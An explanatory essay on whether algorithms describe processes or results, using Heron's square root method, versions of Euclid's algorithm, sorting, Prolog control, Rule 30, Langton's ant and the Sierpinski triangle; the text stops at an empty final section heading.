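# Does an Algorithm Describe a Process or Its Results? Why Programs Can Look Unlike What They Produce

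## What is the difference between describing a thing and describing how to make it?

A computer program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can carry out. The instructions fix what happens at each step, but the text usually doesn't describe the overall result. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked on this gap between instructions and outcome since the early years of electronic computing, partly because programmers have to know what their programs will do. The gap also raises a question about minds. If a program made decisions the way people do, would someone who read its code understand those decisions? The gap is older than computers and appears even in school geometry.

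Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a circle in two ways. The first defines it as the set of all points equidistant from a given point. Simon calls this a state description, which can be used to recognise a thing. The second explains how to construct a circle by fixing one arm of a compass and rotating the other until it returns to its starting point. He calls this a process description, which can be used to make a thing.

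With only the first sentence, a reader could check a finished curve with a ruler but wouldn't know how to draw one. The second is enough to draw circles without ever thinking about equal distance. The two sentences specify the same figure because the gap between the arms of a compass stays the same throughout the turn, which neither sentence mentions. Every point under the pencil is therefore equally far from the fixed arm, and a full turn covers all the points at that distance. Simon remarks that this is implicit in Euclid.

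Simon's other examples of state descriptions are pictures, blueprints, most diagrams and the structural formulae of chemistry. Recipes, differential equations and the equations for chemical reactions are process descriptions. A differential equation belongs with recipes because it relates the state of a system at one moment to its state a moment later. Simon illustrates the difference with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, which one can write out term by term or replace with the rule "add 2 to the previous number". Based on the biology of his day, he also thought that genetic material holds a series of instructions for building and maintaining an organism from nutrients, rather than a picture of the organism.

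Simon argues more broadly that to pose a problem is to give a state description of its solution, and to solve it is to find a sequence of actions that leads there from the present state. He summarises the task as "given a blueprint, to find the corresponding recipe". He uses this to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can recognise the answer to a question without already knowing it. Plato concluded that learning must be a kind of remembering. Simon's account doesn't require remembering, because the person has the state description from the start and can check each attempt against it without already knowing the process that produces a match.

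### The square root, described both ways

Arithmetic offers a case where both descriptions fit on a line and the link between them takes only a little algebra to prove. Abelson and Sussman use it in their textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, which Source Academy publishes online with JavaScript versions beside the original Lisp. Their definition is the usual one:

√x = the y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x

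With this definition, we can check whether 1.5 is the square root of 2 (1.5² is 2.25, so it isn't). We can also prove general facts, such as that the root of a product is the product of the roots, because if a² = x and b² = z, then (ab)² = xz. But the definition contains no method for getting from 2 to 1.4142. Abelson and Sussman rewrite it in something close to programming notation, as "the y with y ≥ 0 and square(y) equal to x", and observe that this only begs the question, since a machine would still need a way to find y.

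The way they give goes back to Heron of Alexandria, in the first century CE. Take a positive guess g. Divide x by g, replace g by the average of g and x/g, and repeat. For x = 2, starting from 1:

| Guess g | 2/g | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.3333 | 1.4167 |
| 1.4167 | 1.4118 | 1.4142 |

Another round changes the guess only from the sixth decimal place on. Why should the number that emerges have anything to do with squares, when the instruction mentions only dividing and averaging? Suppose a guess has stopped changing, so that the new g equals the old one:

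g = (g + x/g) / 2

Multiplying both sides by 2 gives 2g = g + x/g. Subtracting g from both sides leaves g = x/g, and multiplying by g gives g² = x. Also, g is positive because it is an average of positive numbers. So a guess that averaging leaves unchanged satisfies both halves of the definition.

The guesses do settle on √x, and a second piece of algebra shows how fast. Subtracting √x from the new guess gives (g − √x)² / 2g, the old error squared and divided by twice the old guess. A square cannot be negative, so from the second guess onwards every guess is at or above the root, and from there each error is at most half the one before. In practice the error shrinks much faster. For x = 2, the errors after the first three rounds are about 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002.

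In exact arithmetic, though, the guesses for the square root of 2 never stop changing, because each is a fraction and no fraction squares to 2. A working program therefore needs a rule for when to stop. The textbook's first version stops when the square of the guess is within 0.001 of x, which the textbook itself describes as not a very good test. Given 9, the program returns 3.00009155413138. Given 0.0001, it returns roughly 0.0323, which is over 200% more than the true root of 0.01. For very large numbers, rounding can keep every guess outside the tolerance, so the program runs forever.

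The stopping rule is also a partial exception to the claim that a procedure contains no trace of its purpose. This one squares the guess and compares the result with x, which is an approximate form of the definition of a square root. The whole procedure fits Simon's account, with a process for reaching a goal and a test for having reached it. But an exercise in the same textbook replaces that test with one that stops when the guess changes by only a very small fraction of itself. The resulting program never squares anything. To find out what it computes, a reader who didn't know Heron's method would have to do the algebra above, or run the program on a few numbers and guess.

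Even "stops changing" is an awkward test on real machines. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra admits to a mistake in dealing with this problem. When he was helping to implement the programming language ALGOL 60, his group decided that the machine should treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. They had in mind repeated approximations like Heron's, which can keep changing slightly near an answer without settling on it. But a = b and b = c then no longer guaranteed a = c, which made the operation nearly useless, and they quickly reversed the decision.

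### Program, process, result

In the square root example, the *program* is the written instructions: start from 1, average, test, repeat. The *process* (or *run*) is the sequence of divisions, averages and tests that a machine performs when it follows those instructions on the input 2, passing through 1, 1.5 and 1.4167. The *result* (or *output*) is the number the run produces, here 1.4142. The *function computed* is the pairing of every input with its result. The *specification* describes what the result must be, the non-negative number whose square is x, without describing how to reach it.

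The function this program computes differs from its specification. For an input of 9, the specification requires 3, but the program returns 3.00009155413138. If the specification is loosened to "a non-negative number whose square is within 0.001 of x", the program meets it whenever it finishes, even with its bad answer for 0.0001. Calling a program correct means claiming that its results meet a specification. Abelson and Sussman point out that this is a "what is" statement about an object made entirely of "how to" statements, and that much of the technical difficulty of proving programs correct lies in getting from one kind to the other. Language designers have also tried to automate Simon's translation, so that a programmer states only what is wanted and the system works out the steps. According to the textbook, this cannot work in general, though it has succeeded in some important areas.

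Process and function need separate words because quite different runs can end in the same place. Dijkstra compares two programs that check whether two lists of numbers are identical. One goes through to the end of the lists whatever it meets, and the other quits at the first mismatch. Their answers agree on every pair of lists, but the runs can differ in length, by a single step or by a million. He concludes that such programs are "equivalent in that sense and a priori not in any other". (Which of the two, process or function, deserves the name "algorithm" is a matter of dispute.)

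### Text space and time

Dijkstra's "Go To Statement Considered Harmful" argues that the true subject matter of a programmer's work is the process. The *Communications of the ACM* printed this short article in March 1968; Dijkstra had titled it *A Case against the GO TO Statement*. The programmer's activity ends with a finished text, he writes, but the process has to bring about the desired effect, and the machine makes that process out of the programmer's sight. He adds that our intellectual powers are "rather geared to master static relations" and that we are relatively poor at visualising processes evolving in time. He concludes that a sensible programmer keeps the correspondence between the text and the process as simple as possible.

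Three lines are enough to show what he means by a program spread out in "text space" and a process spread out in time:

```
g = 1
repeat 3 times:
    replace g by the average of g and 2/g
```

The text is three lines long. During a run, the last line executes three times, each time with a different value of g. Changing the 3 to 1000 adds three characters to the text and 997 averagings to the run.

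Suppose somebody halts the run and wants to record how far it has got. They need to note both the line and the number of the repetition, because the run passes through the last line repeatedly. If it has just completed that line for the second time, g is 1.4167. Dijkstra calls the pointer to the line a textual index and the repetition counter a dynamic index. He wants such coordinates because the value of a variable has a meaning only relative to the progress of the run. His example is a program that counts people entering an empty room by adding 1 to n whenever somebody comes in. After a person walks in but before the machine adds 1, n is one less than the number of people in the room.

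This was his complaint against the "go to" statement, an instruction that makes the machine jump to another labelled line. In a program full of such jumps, a place in the text no longer corresponds in any simple way to a stage in the run. A count of every action since the start still identifies each moment uniquely, but Dijkstra calls it "utterly unhelpful", because it is very hard to work out from that count when n is one short.

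Dijkstra cited no experiments for his remark about human powers, but some now exist that bear on it. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) studied people who worked through small programs in their heads. In the first of four experiments, 15 participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value for every name in shuffled order. They could remember about seven pairs and tended to attach remembered values to the wrong names. When participants traced short programs without loops or functions, about half went line by line as a machine would, and the other half started at the bottom and looked up values as they needed them. The second group made more memory errors, though the difference disappeared once the code contained functions.

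Picturing motion may be harder still. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (Balaban and Ullman, 2025) concludes that people can probably move only one imagined object at a time. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), people could easily imagine the path of a single ball after it vanished from view, but could not keep track of two. Both studies fit Dijkstra's remark, but neither tests it directly, because neither compares a static task with a similar one that unfolds in time, and imagining falling balls differs from following variables in a loop.

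If people are bad at following runs, one response is to stop trying, and Dijkstra moved steadily in that direction. In *Structured programming* he still treats a claim of correctness as a claim about the computations that a program may evoke, but he adds that there are far too many of them to sample, so the proof should depend on the program's text alone. By the time of *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he was calling reasoning about programs through their behaviour a tremendous waste of mental effort. He illustrates this with a puzzle that removes two opposite corner squares from an 8 by 8 board and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. Instead of trying every arrangement, one can colour the board like a chessboard and notice that each domino covers one white and one black square, while the two missing corners have the same colour. This shows that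 no arrangement can work, without the need to check any of them.

The algebra for the square root was an argument of that type. It covered every positive x and every positive first guess without running the program. Lampson (2023) explains that when a program executes one command after another, nothing alters the state of the system between commands, so a reader can reason from the static text about an infinite number of possible sequences of states.

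Such a proof, however, needs a specification as well as a program. Dijkstra calls a program on its own "no more than half a conjecture", and the specification is the other half. The proof that Heron's guesses approach √x starts with √x as the stated target. Someone who had only the three-line loop would first have to guess that it computes a square root.

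## Does an algorithm describe a process or its results?

Most people would call Heron's method an algorithm, but it is harder to say when two programs are the same algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, quotes a leading textbook that defines the word only informally, as a well-defined computational procedure that takes in some values and produces others. This definition mentions both a procedure and its output, so it doesn't settle whether two programs are the same algorithm when they follow different procedures but always produce the same output. Computer scientists and philosophers have given several incompatible answers.

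### Functions, rules and commands

Mathematicians had already faced a similar choice in defining functions. According to *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, students now learn that a function is a set of input-output pairs, a definition that Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed in 1829 and that mathematicians thought far too general to be useful until 1870. This definition leaves out how to get from an input to its output.

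The logician Alonzo Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, treats a function as a rule and asks when two functions are the same. We can count them as the same if they accept the same inputs and give the same value for each. Church calls this treating functions "in extension". We can also count them as different if their rules differ in meaning, even when their results always agree. He calls these functions "in intension".

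The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares adding 1 to a number with adding 2 and then subtracting 1. Given 5, both rules yield 6, but the longer one goes through 7 on the way. In extension this is one function, and in intension there may be two. Whether there are two depends on how finely we distinguish rules, and Church thought the idea of a "difference in meaning" too vague to settle that. One can make it exact in various ways, he says, so there are many notions of function in intension. (Philosophers of language use the word differently. On their usage the two rules agree even in intension, because they give the same values in every possible world.)

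People who study the meaning of programs divide along similar lines. Denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical object as its meaning. In simple cases that object is the function from inputs to results, so two programs that compute the same function mean the same thing. Müller (2017) credits this approach to Dana Scott in *Intensional Constructed Numbers*. Operational semantics defines a program's meaning by describing the steps a machine takes to run it.

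If an algorithm were just the function it computes, every correct sorting program would be the same algorithm, and it would make no sense to ask which sorting algorithm is fastest. Müller denies that an algorithm is either a computable function or a program. The function may still be all that matters to an engineer who wants to swap one part of a system for another.

Yanofsky places algorithms between programs and functions. He imagines a professor who teaches an algorithm and asks the class to program it at home. Students working independently would hand in many different programs, but we would still say the professor had taught one algorithm. Yanofsky therefore defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same, much as a fraction is the set of all the ways of writing it (3/5, 6/10, 3000/5000). For example, two programs are essentially the same if they perform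 two unrelated tasks in opposite orders, or if one repeats a task n times in a loop while the other repeats it n − 1 times and then does it once more outside the loop. If we decided that no two programs are ever essentially the same, every program would be its own algorithm. We could also treat all programs that compute the same function as the same, but then algorithms would just be functions in extension. Yanofsky's own rules fall between these extremes, though he calls the choice of rules "really a subjective decision".

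*On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2014) summarises a different formal account by the logician Yiannis Moschovakis. He builds algorithms from recursive definitions, in which a function may appear in its own defining equation. Systems of such definitions count as the same algorithm when they have the same structure.

Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, thinks that algorithms aren't descriptions. In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), she argues that an algorithm is imperative, like a command, and that neither the written text nor the run is the algorithm. In a later post for the *Communications of the ACM*, she argues that declarative objects, such as definitions and lists of facts, don't do anything, and that we explain an algorithm by telling people what to do. Hill accepts that this excludes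 even the Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that theorists use to define what is computable. A Turing machine on paper is a collection of symbols with a table of transitions, and it "just sits there".

A command such as "shut the door" is neither true nor false, so it can't describe anything correctly or incorrectly, but we can easily turn it into a description of what happens when somebody obeys it. "Replace g by the average of g and 2/g" becomes "each guess is the average of the last guess and 2 divided by it". Simon included recipes among his process descriptions, and the disagreement with Hill is partly about grammar. Her view also separates an algorithm from its results less sharply than it first seems to, because she counts the goal and the preconditions among an algorithm's properties. By that standard, Heron's three-line loop is only part of the algorithm, because it doesn't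 include the goal.

### Euclid's method, twice

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both of them exactly. Euclid described a way to find it, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, consider two versions. One of them uses division:

```
divide the larger number by the smaller
if there is no remainder, output the smaller number
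otherwise replace the larger number by the remainder, and repeat
```

The other, which is closer to what Euclid wrote, uses only subtraction:

```
if the two numbers are equal, output that number
otherwise replace the larger number by the larger minus the smaller,
    and repeat
```

Here are both runs for 1071 and 462, with the subtractions beside the division they correspond to:

| Division | Remainder | By subtraction |
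|---|---|---|
| 1071 by 462 | 147 | 1071 → 609 → 147 |
| 462 by 147 | 21 | 462 → 315 → 168 → 21 |
| 147 by 21 | 0 | 147 → 126 → 105 → 84 → 63 → 42 → 21 |

Both versions output 21, but the division version takes three divisions and the subtraction version takes 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 subtractions. The last group has six subtractions, although 21 goes into 147 seven times, because the subtraction version stops when the two numbers are equal.

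Replacing the larger number with the difference leaves the pair's common divisors unchanged, including the greatest. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides their difference, 609, and any number that divides both 609 and 462 also divides their sum, 1071. Each subtraction also makes one number smaller while keeping both above zero, so the run has to end, and it can only end when the numbers are equal. The greatest common divisor of two equal numbers is the number itself. The same argument covers the division version, since a division performs several subtractions at once. Both programs therefore compute the same function for every pair of positive whole numbers, although neither text refers to a common divisor.

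Blass and colleagues give reasons to count the subtraction and division versions as two algorithms, and reasons to count them as one. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who has learned to subtract but not to divide could carry it out. It also takes several steps to do what the division version does in one. But most mathematicians would call either version "the Euclidean algorithm". When asked what that algorithm is, they usually give the division version, even though Euclid gave the subtraction version.

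Comparing the steps doesn't settle it either, because we first have to decide what counts as a step. Suppose we program both versions for a Turing machine and write numbers as rows of tally marks. The natural way to divide one row by another is to subtract the smaller repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. They differ again if the machine works with decimal digits and does long division, but then we have to ask whether converting tally marks to decimals has changed the algorithm.

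Another variant replaces the remainder with the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller one, which may be above or below the larger number. For 8 and 5, the ordinary version goes through the pairs (8, 5), (5, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 1), and then outputs 1. The nearest multiple of 5 to 8 is 10, which is 2 away, so the variant goes through (8, 5), (5, 2) and (2, 1) before it outputs 1. The two runs share only their first and last pairs, but people call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

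Programs based on different ideas can also go through the same numbers. Blass and colleagues describe a program that keeps the two original numbers fixed and maintains a single candidate, which starts as one of the two. Whenever the candidate fails to divide one of the originals, the remainder becomes the new candidate. They think this is a different algorithm because it comes from a different idea, a more abstract proof that a greatest common divisor exists. Starting with 462, the candidate goes through 462, 147 and 21, exactly the numbers by which the Euclidean version divides, so a person who watched only those numbers couldn't tell the two ideas apart.

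### Can anyone define "the same algorithm"?

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. It had to allow programs in different languages to express the same algorithm, and programs for the same function to express different ones. Shore called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". In their response, Blass and colleagues agree with him and argue that no precise relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

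Part of the argument is that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. If one person invents an algorithm and another publishes a modified version, the inventor is more likely than the other to say that nothing has changed. Even people with no such stake can reasonably disagree about whether the two versions of Euclid's method are the same algorithm.

The same person may also give different answers for different purposes. Imagine one program that turns a text into a second text, and a second program that reads that text and produces a result. We could run the first program to the end, store its output, and then run the second program on it. Or we could store nothing and rerun the first program from the start whenever the second needs a character, which saves memory but takes much longer. The difference matters on a device with very little memory, but a programmer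 with plenty of memory and time might regard it as a detail. A mathematician who wants to use an algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it.

Blass and colleagues think a problem remains even when we fix one person and one purpose. Their example is how Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically. He splits the pile into stacks of about three to five papers. He sorts each stack by insertion sort, placing each paper in its proper position among those already in order. Then he merges the stacks in pairs until one is left.

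With 64 papers, he would start with 16 stacks of 4. But he could also start with 8 stacks of 8, and it seems fussy to call that a new algorithm. The same goes for 4 stacks of 16, then 2 stacks of 32, then one stack of 64, which leaves nothing to merge, so the whole job is insertion sort. Going the other way, he could start with 32 stacks of 2, or with 64 single papers. Single papers need no insertion, so the whole job is merging, and the algorithm is what programmers call mergesort. Almost everyone regards insertion sort and mergesort as different algorithms, yet a chain of small changes connects them, and at least some people would say each change leaves the algorithm the same.

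This is a problem for any precise definition because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. If every link in the chain counts as sameness, insertion sort and mergesort must also be the same. Avoiding that result means excluding at least one link, and no link seems like the right one to exclude.

Blass and colleagues point out that the exam chain works only for a fixed number of papers. An algorithm normally has to handle piles of any size, and if we start from mergesort and keep increasing the size of the starting stacks, we never reach a version that is insertion sort for every pile. A separate sequence starts from insertion sort and moves towards mergesort, with other versions between the two sequences. This makes the argument less straightforward for algorithms in the usual sense, but a reader who accepts the small changes for 64 papers still has to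 explain where the difference begins.

Bergstra and Middelburg don't think any of this makes the search for a definition pointless. They consider the argument from differing opinions weak, because people are bound to disagree about a notion until somebody defines it precisely. They also think many of the arguments reflect the habits of particular fields, such as the study of running times. Their own proposal covers only very simple programs, which set and read single bits, jump forward and stop. Two such programs count as the same algorithm if they behave the same way when run. They also count as the same if they differ only in which storage places they use for intermediate bits, whether 0 or 1 stands for a given intermediate value, or the order of two neighbouring instructions when that order never matters. Even here, they are unsure about some cases, such as a program with an extra instruction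 that can't affect the result.

This reply answers the argument from disagreement but not the chain. A precise definition still has to draw a line that many people will find arbitrary, though its defenders can accept that. Müller says that anyone who thinks insertion sort and bubble sort (which swaps neighbouring entries that are in the wrong order) are different algorithms ought to be able to prove it. He adds that a good definition might show them to be the same, and that science often produces results that go against intuition. The two sides are also answering slightly different questions. Blass and colleagues deny that one definition can capture everything people mean by "the same algorithm", while Bergstra and Middelburg want a definition that captures it "to a reasonable degree". It seems quite possible that both are right, and that there are several useful definitions for different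 purposes but no single correct one.

### Texts that hide the result and texts that display it

The distance between a program's text and its results varies a great deal from program to program. Here is one form of bubble sort, for a list of n numbers:

```
repeat n − 1 times:
    go through the list from left to right
    whenever a number is larger than the next one, swap them
```

The passes turn [4, 2, 3, 1] into [2, 3, 1, 4], then [2, 1, 3, 4], and finally [1, 2, 3, 4]. The specification of sorting requires the list to keep the same entries, with no entry larger than the next. The program contains neither condition, because being in order is a property of the whole list and the program deals with only one pair at a time. To see that the list ends up in order, a reader has to notice that the first pass carries the largest number to the end, the next carries the second largest to the place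 before it, and so on.

Suppose somebody writes n − 2 by mistake. The text still looks just as much like a sorting program. With four different numbers, it still sorts 18 of the 24 possible starting orders. It fails on the other six, where the smallest number starts at the far right, because that number needs to move three places to the left and each pass moves it only one.

A lookup table is at the other end of the scale:

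```
if x is 1, output 1
if x is 2, output 1.4142
if x is 3, output 1.7321
if x is 4, output 2
```

Suppose a program looks up square roots in a table that includes 3 but not 5. Its text is very nearly the function it computes, since it lists every input beside its result. A reader can find the result for 3 without doing any arithmetic. But nothing in the text identifies the results as square roots, and there is no result for 5. Tables also grow quickly. A table of greatest common divisors for every pair of numbers up to 1071 would need 1,147,041 entries, while Euclid's method takes a few lines and works for numbers of any size.

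No sharp boundary separates looking up an answer from working it out. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree containing 63 yes-or-no questions. A program following the tree asks only six of them, and each answer determines the next question. Another program could ask all 63 at the start and look up the result in a table with a row for each of the 2⁶³ combinations of answers. Other programs fall between these two. They ask the first two or three questions in advance, look up that part of the path in a small table, and ask the remaining questions one by one. As with the exam papers, adding one more question to the table hardly seems to make a new algorithm.

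Logic programming seems to reverse the usual arrangement, because the programmer writes down facts and conditions, and the system searches for something that satisfies them. A sorting program can then be almost a copy of the specification:

```
y is a sorted version of x if
    y has the same entries as x, and
    no entry of y is larger than the next
```

This text describes the result and contains no swaps, passes or merges, so the system has to supply a way of finding y. A simple way is to try every arrangement of x until one is in order. This takes at most 24 attempts for four different numbers, but up to 3,628,800 for ten.

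Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, expressed the relation as an equation in the title of his article *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979). The logic is the knowledge the program uses, and the control is the strategy for using it. On Kowalski's account, the logic determines what the algorithm means and the control affects only its efficiency. Changing the control but keeping the logic gives a different algorithm for the same problem. The sorting text above is therefore only half of an algorithm. This partly supports Hill, because the declarative half doesn't do anything without a strategy for using it.

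But control can also affect whether a program produces an answer at all, not just how fast. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, normally tries rules in the order in which they appear and checks the conditions in each rule from left to right. Take the rules "X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y" and "X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y". If Ann is Bob's parent and someone asks whether Ann is Bob's ancestor, the first rule gives the answer at once. If the rules are in the opposite order, Prolog starts by looking for some Z of whom Ann is an ancestor, which leads it back to the same rule and the same search. It repeats this endlessly and never produces an answer, even though reversing the rules doesn't change their logical content.

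We therefore have to know how the machine will treat a text before we can work out what it will produce. This is also true of ordinary programming languages. Blass and colleagues note that C can let the compiler, the program that translates the text for the machine, choose the order in which the machine evaluates the parts of an expression. In some programs that choice affects the result.

A program, its input and the machine it runs on together determine what happens, if we treat any random numbers as part of the input. Given 1071 and 462, the division version of Euclid's method can output only 21. The program doesn't state that result, though, because 21 appears in neither its text nor the input, and a reader has to work it out. People can agree on this whether they think an algorithm is a function, a series of steps, a class of programs or a command.

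A specification can also determine a result without stating it. "The largest number that divides both 1071 and 462" fits only 21.

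## Why do short programs produce things their text does not suggest?

The steps of Euclid's method don't refer to common divisors, but a paragraph of reasoning shows that it finds them. Some shorter programs produce patterns that hardly anyone would guess from the text. Readers can work through the examples below by hand on squared paper.

### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells with one fixed rule that updates every cell at each step, looking only at nearby cells. In the simplest kind the cells form a single row, and each is black (1) or white (0). The new colour of a cell depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Here is the one for Rule 30:

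| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The name comes from the lower line, since 00011110 is 30 in binary. According to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the rule in 1983. It also fits in a formula:

new = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of them is.

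The top row has one black cell (1), and every other cell in it is white (0). Each later row comes from the row above it. For example, step 1 gives 111 with white cells on both sides. In step 2, each group of three neighbouring cells in that row determines one new cell: 001 gives 1, 011 gives 1, 111 gives 0, 110 gives 0 and 100 gives 1. The new row is 11001.

```
step 0:          1
step 1:        1 1 1
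step 2:      1 1 0 0 1
step 3:    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
step 4:  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram recalls that he first assumed such a simple rule must make a simple pattern. After 300 steps the picture is a large triangle with diagonal stripes down its left side and an irregular scatter of black and white elsewhere, full of small white triangles of different sizes. Wolfram reports in *A New Kind of Science* that the stripes repeat, but at longer intervals further in from the left edge. Three cells in, the colours along a diagonal repeat every 2 steps. The period reaches 4 at eight cells in, 8 at 29 and 16 at 400.

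The centre column, directly below the starting cell, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. It looks like a record of coin flips, and Wolfram has tested whether it behaves like one. It doesn't settle into a repeating sequence in the first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. A fair coin would miss an even split by at least that much about one time in nine. All 4,194,304 possible blocks of 22 black and white cells appear within the first 59 million steps. The first 100,000 cells include a run of 21 black ones, which is rather long, since 100,000 flips of a fair coin would produce a run of 21 or more about one time in twenty. But the longest run in the first million cells is only 22. Wolfram also tried standard statistical tests and a neural network, and found no regularity.

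Before version 6.0, Wolfram's software Mathematica used the rule to produce random integers, as MathWorld notes. For each random 0 or 1, it ran the automaton for one more step and returned the centre cell, according to Wolfram Science. A computer can't store a row that keeps getting wider, so Mathematica joined the row's two ends in a ring.

The column is still not random in the way coin flips are, because starting from one black cell produces the same column every time. The tests also prove nothing about steps that nobody has computed. Wolfram describes a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million more.

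For a *random* starting row, the centre cell is provably equally likely to be black or white at every step. Suppose we flip the colour of the starting cell t places to the left of the centre. At step 1 this flips the cell one place further right, because the XOR's left input has changed and the other two cells haven't. The same happens one place further right at each step, so the centre cell flips at step t. The possible starting rows therefore fall into pairs, with one row in each pair giving a black centre cell at step t and the other a white one. But we can't infer from this what happens after any particular start, including the one with a single black cell.

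### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced his ant in 1986, in research on artificial life. The "ant" is a marker that sits on one cell of a square grid and faces north, east, south or west. At each step it does the following:

```
on a white cell, turn right; on a black cell, turn left
change the colour of the cell, then move forward one cell
```

An ant starts on a white grid, facing north. It turns right four times, paints a block of four cells black and returns to its starting cell. That cell is now black, so the ant turns left, changes the cell back to white and makes a second loop on the other side. After eight steps it is on the starting cell again, with six black cells around it in a figure that looks the same upside down.

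*How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes how the ant keeps producing symmetrical figures of this kind for about 500 steps. Its path then becomes erratic until around step 10,000, when it starts to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle moves the ant two cells along both axes, so it travels diagonally and leaves a regular trail known as the highway. The rules contain no reference to 104 steps, 10,000 steps or a diagonal.

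Mathematicians have proved that the ant can't stay inside any finite region. *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) gives a short argument, slightly simplified here. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its horizontal and vertical moves alternate. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, the squares it lands on also alternate in colour. The ant therefore enters a given cell either always horizontally or always vertically.

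If the ant stayed inside a finite region forever, it would eventually visit only cells that it keeps returning to. The top row of these cells has a rightmost cell, and from then on the ant would never go to the cell above it or the cell to its right. If the ant enters this cell horizontally, it must always come from the left and turn right to leave downwards. But each visit changes the cell's colour, so the next visit must bring a left turn, which would take the ant to the cell above. If it enters vertically, it must always come from below and turn left, which the colour change also makes impossible. So the ant must eventually leave any finite region.

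Nobody has proved that the ant always builds a highway. Gajardo and colleagues ran it from at least 100 million random starting patterns, each 11 cells by 11, and it reached the 104-step highway every time. They still warn that rare exceptions might exist, because they found some for a similar ant, which uses four colours in a cycle and turns left, left, right or left depending on the colour it finds. When this ant built a highway, the period was almost always 384 steps, but in about two in a billion of those runs it was 928, an exception that a smaller experiment could easily have missed.

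### Three programs for one triangle

The Sierpinski triangle, named after the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński, is a triangle with a triangular hole in the middle, surrounded by three half-size copies of the whole figure. Each copy has its own hole and its own three copies, and so on without end. Here are three programs that draw it:

```
A.  start with a row containing one black cell
    repeat: new = left XOR right

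B.  start with a solid triangle
    repeat: divide each solid triangle into four equal triangles
            and remove the middle one

C.  start at one corner of a triangle
    repeat: pick any of the three corners at random, move halfway
            towards it, and draw a dot
```

Program A is another cellular automaton, Rule 90. Its first rows are 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, which contain the beginnings of the triangle. Applying the rule twice XORs the colours two places to the left and right of a cell with two copies of the cell's own colour. The two copies cancel because XORing a value with itself gives 0, so the cell's colour after two steps is the XOR of the colours two places to its left and right. By the same argument, the distance is 4 after four steps, 8 after eight, and so on.

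Step 4 therefore leaves only two black cells, eight places apart. Each starts a copy of the first four rows, and the copies don't touch until step 8, when they cancel in the middle and leave two black cells again. The picture up to any such point is the picture up to the previous such point, with two copies of it below, on either side of a white gap.

Program B describes the shape more directly, since its text refers to triangles and the removal of their middles. After five rounds, 243 solid triangles remain, covering about 24% of the original area. The text doesn't mention that the remaining area shrinks towards zero if the removal continues forever.

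Program C is called the chaos game. It's easiest to play on squared paper with a right-angled triangle that has corners at (0, 0), (16, 0) and (0, 16), which gives a skewed version of the same figure. If the game starts at (0, 0) and the random choices are the second corner, the third, the first and the third again, the dots land at (8, 0), (4, 8), (2, 4) and (1, 10). A few dozen dots look like a random scatter, but several thousand show the triangle and its holes.

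The holes appear because moving halfway towards a corner shrinks the whole triangle to half its size and places it in that corner. A dot inside the triangle therefore always lands in one of the three corner triangles, never in the middle one. Another move shrinks the middle hole and places a copy of it in the corner, so no dot can land in the smaller holes either. The random choices determine only where in the figure each dot falls. The last ten choices fix its position to within about a thousandth of the triangle's size, and every sequence of ten choices eventually occurs, so the dots come close to every part of the figure.

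Someone who watched only the first few seconds of each run would have little reason to expect the same picture. Rule 90 builds the figure from the top down, and its smallest triangles stay the same size. Repeated removal starts with the large outline and adds ever finer detail. The chaos game scatters dots across the whole figure, gradually filling it in.

Wolfram found a much larger collection of programs that share a result. In *A New Kind of Science*, he describes searching about 8 trillion cellular automaton rules with fewer than four colours for ones that double the width of any starting pattern. He found 4,277 such rules with three colours. He says that the examples he shows each use an at least slightly different scheme, and that some look more like natural systems than like things a person designed to do a job.

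### How the pattern gets there without being in the text

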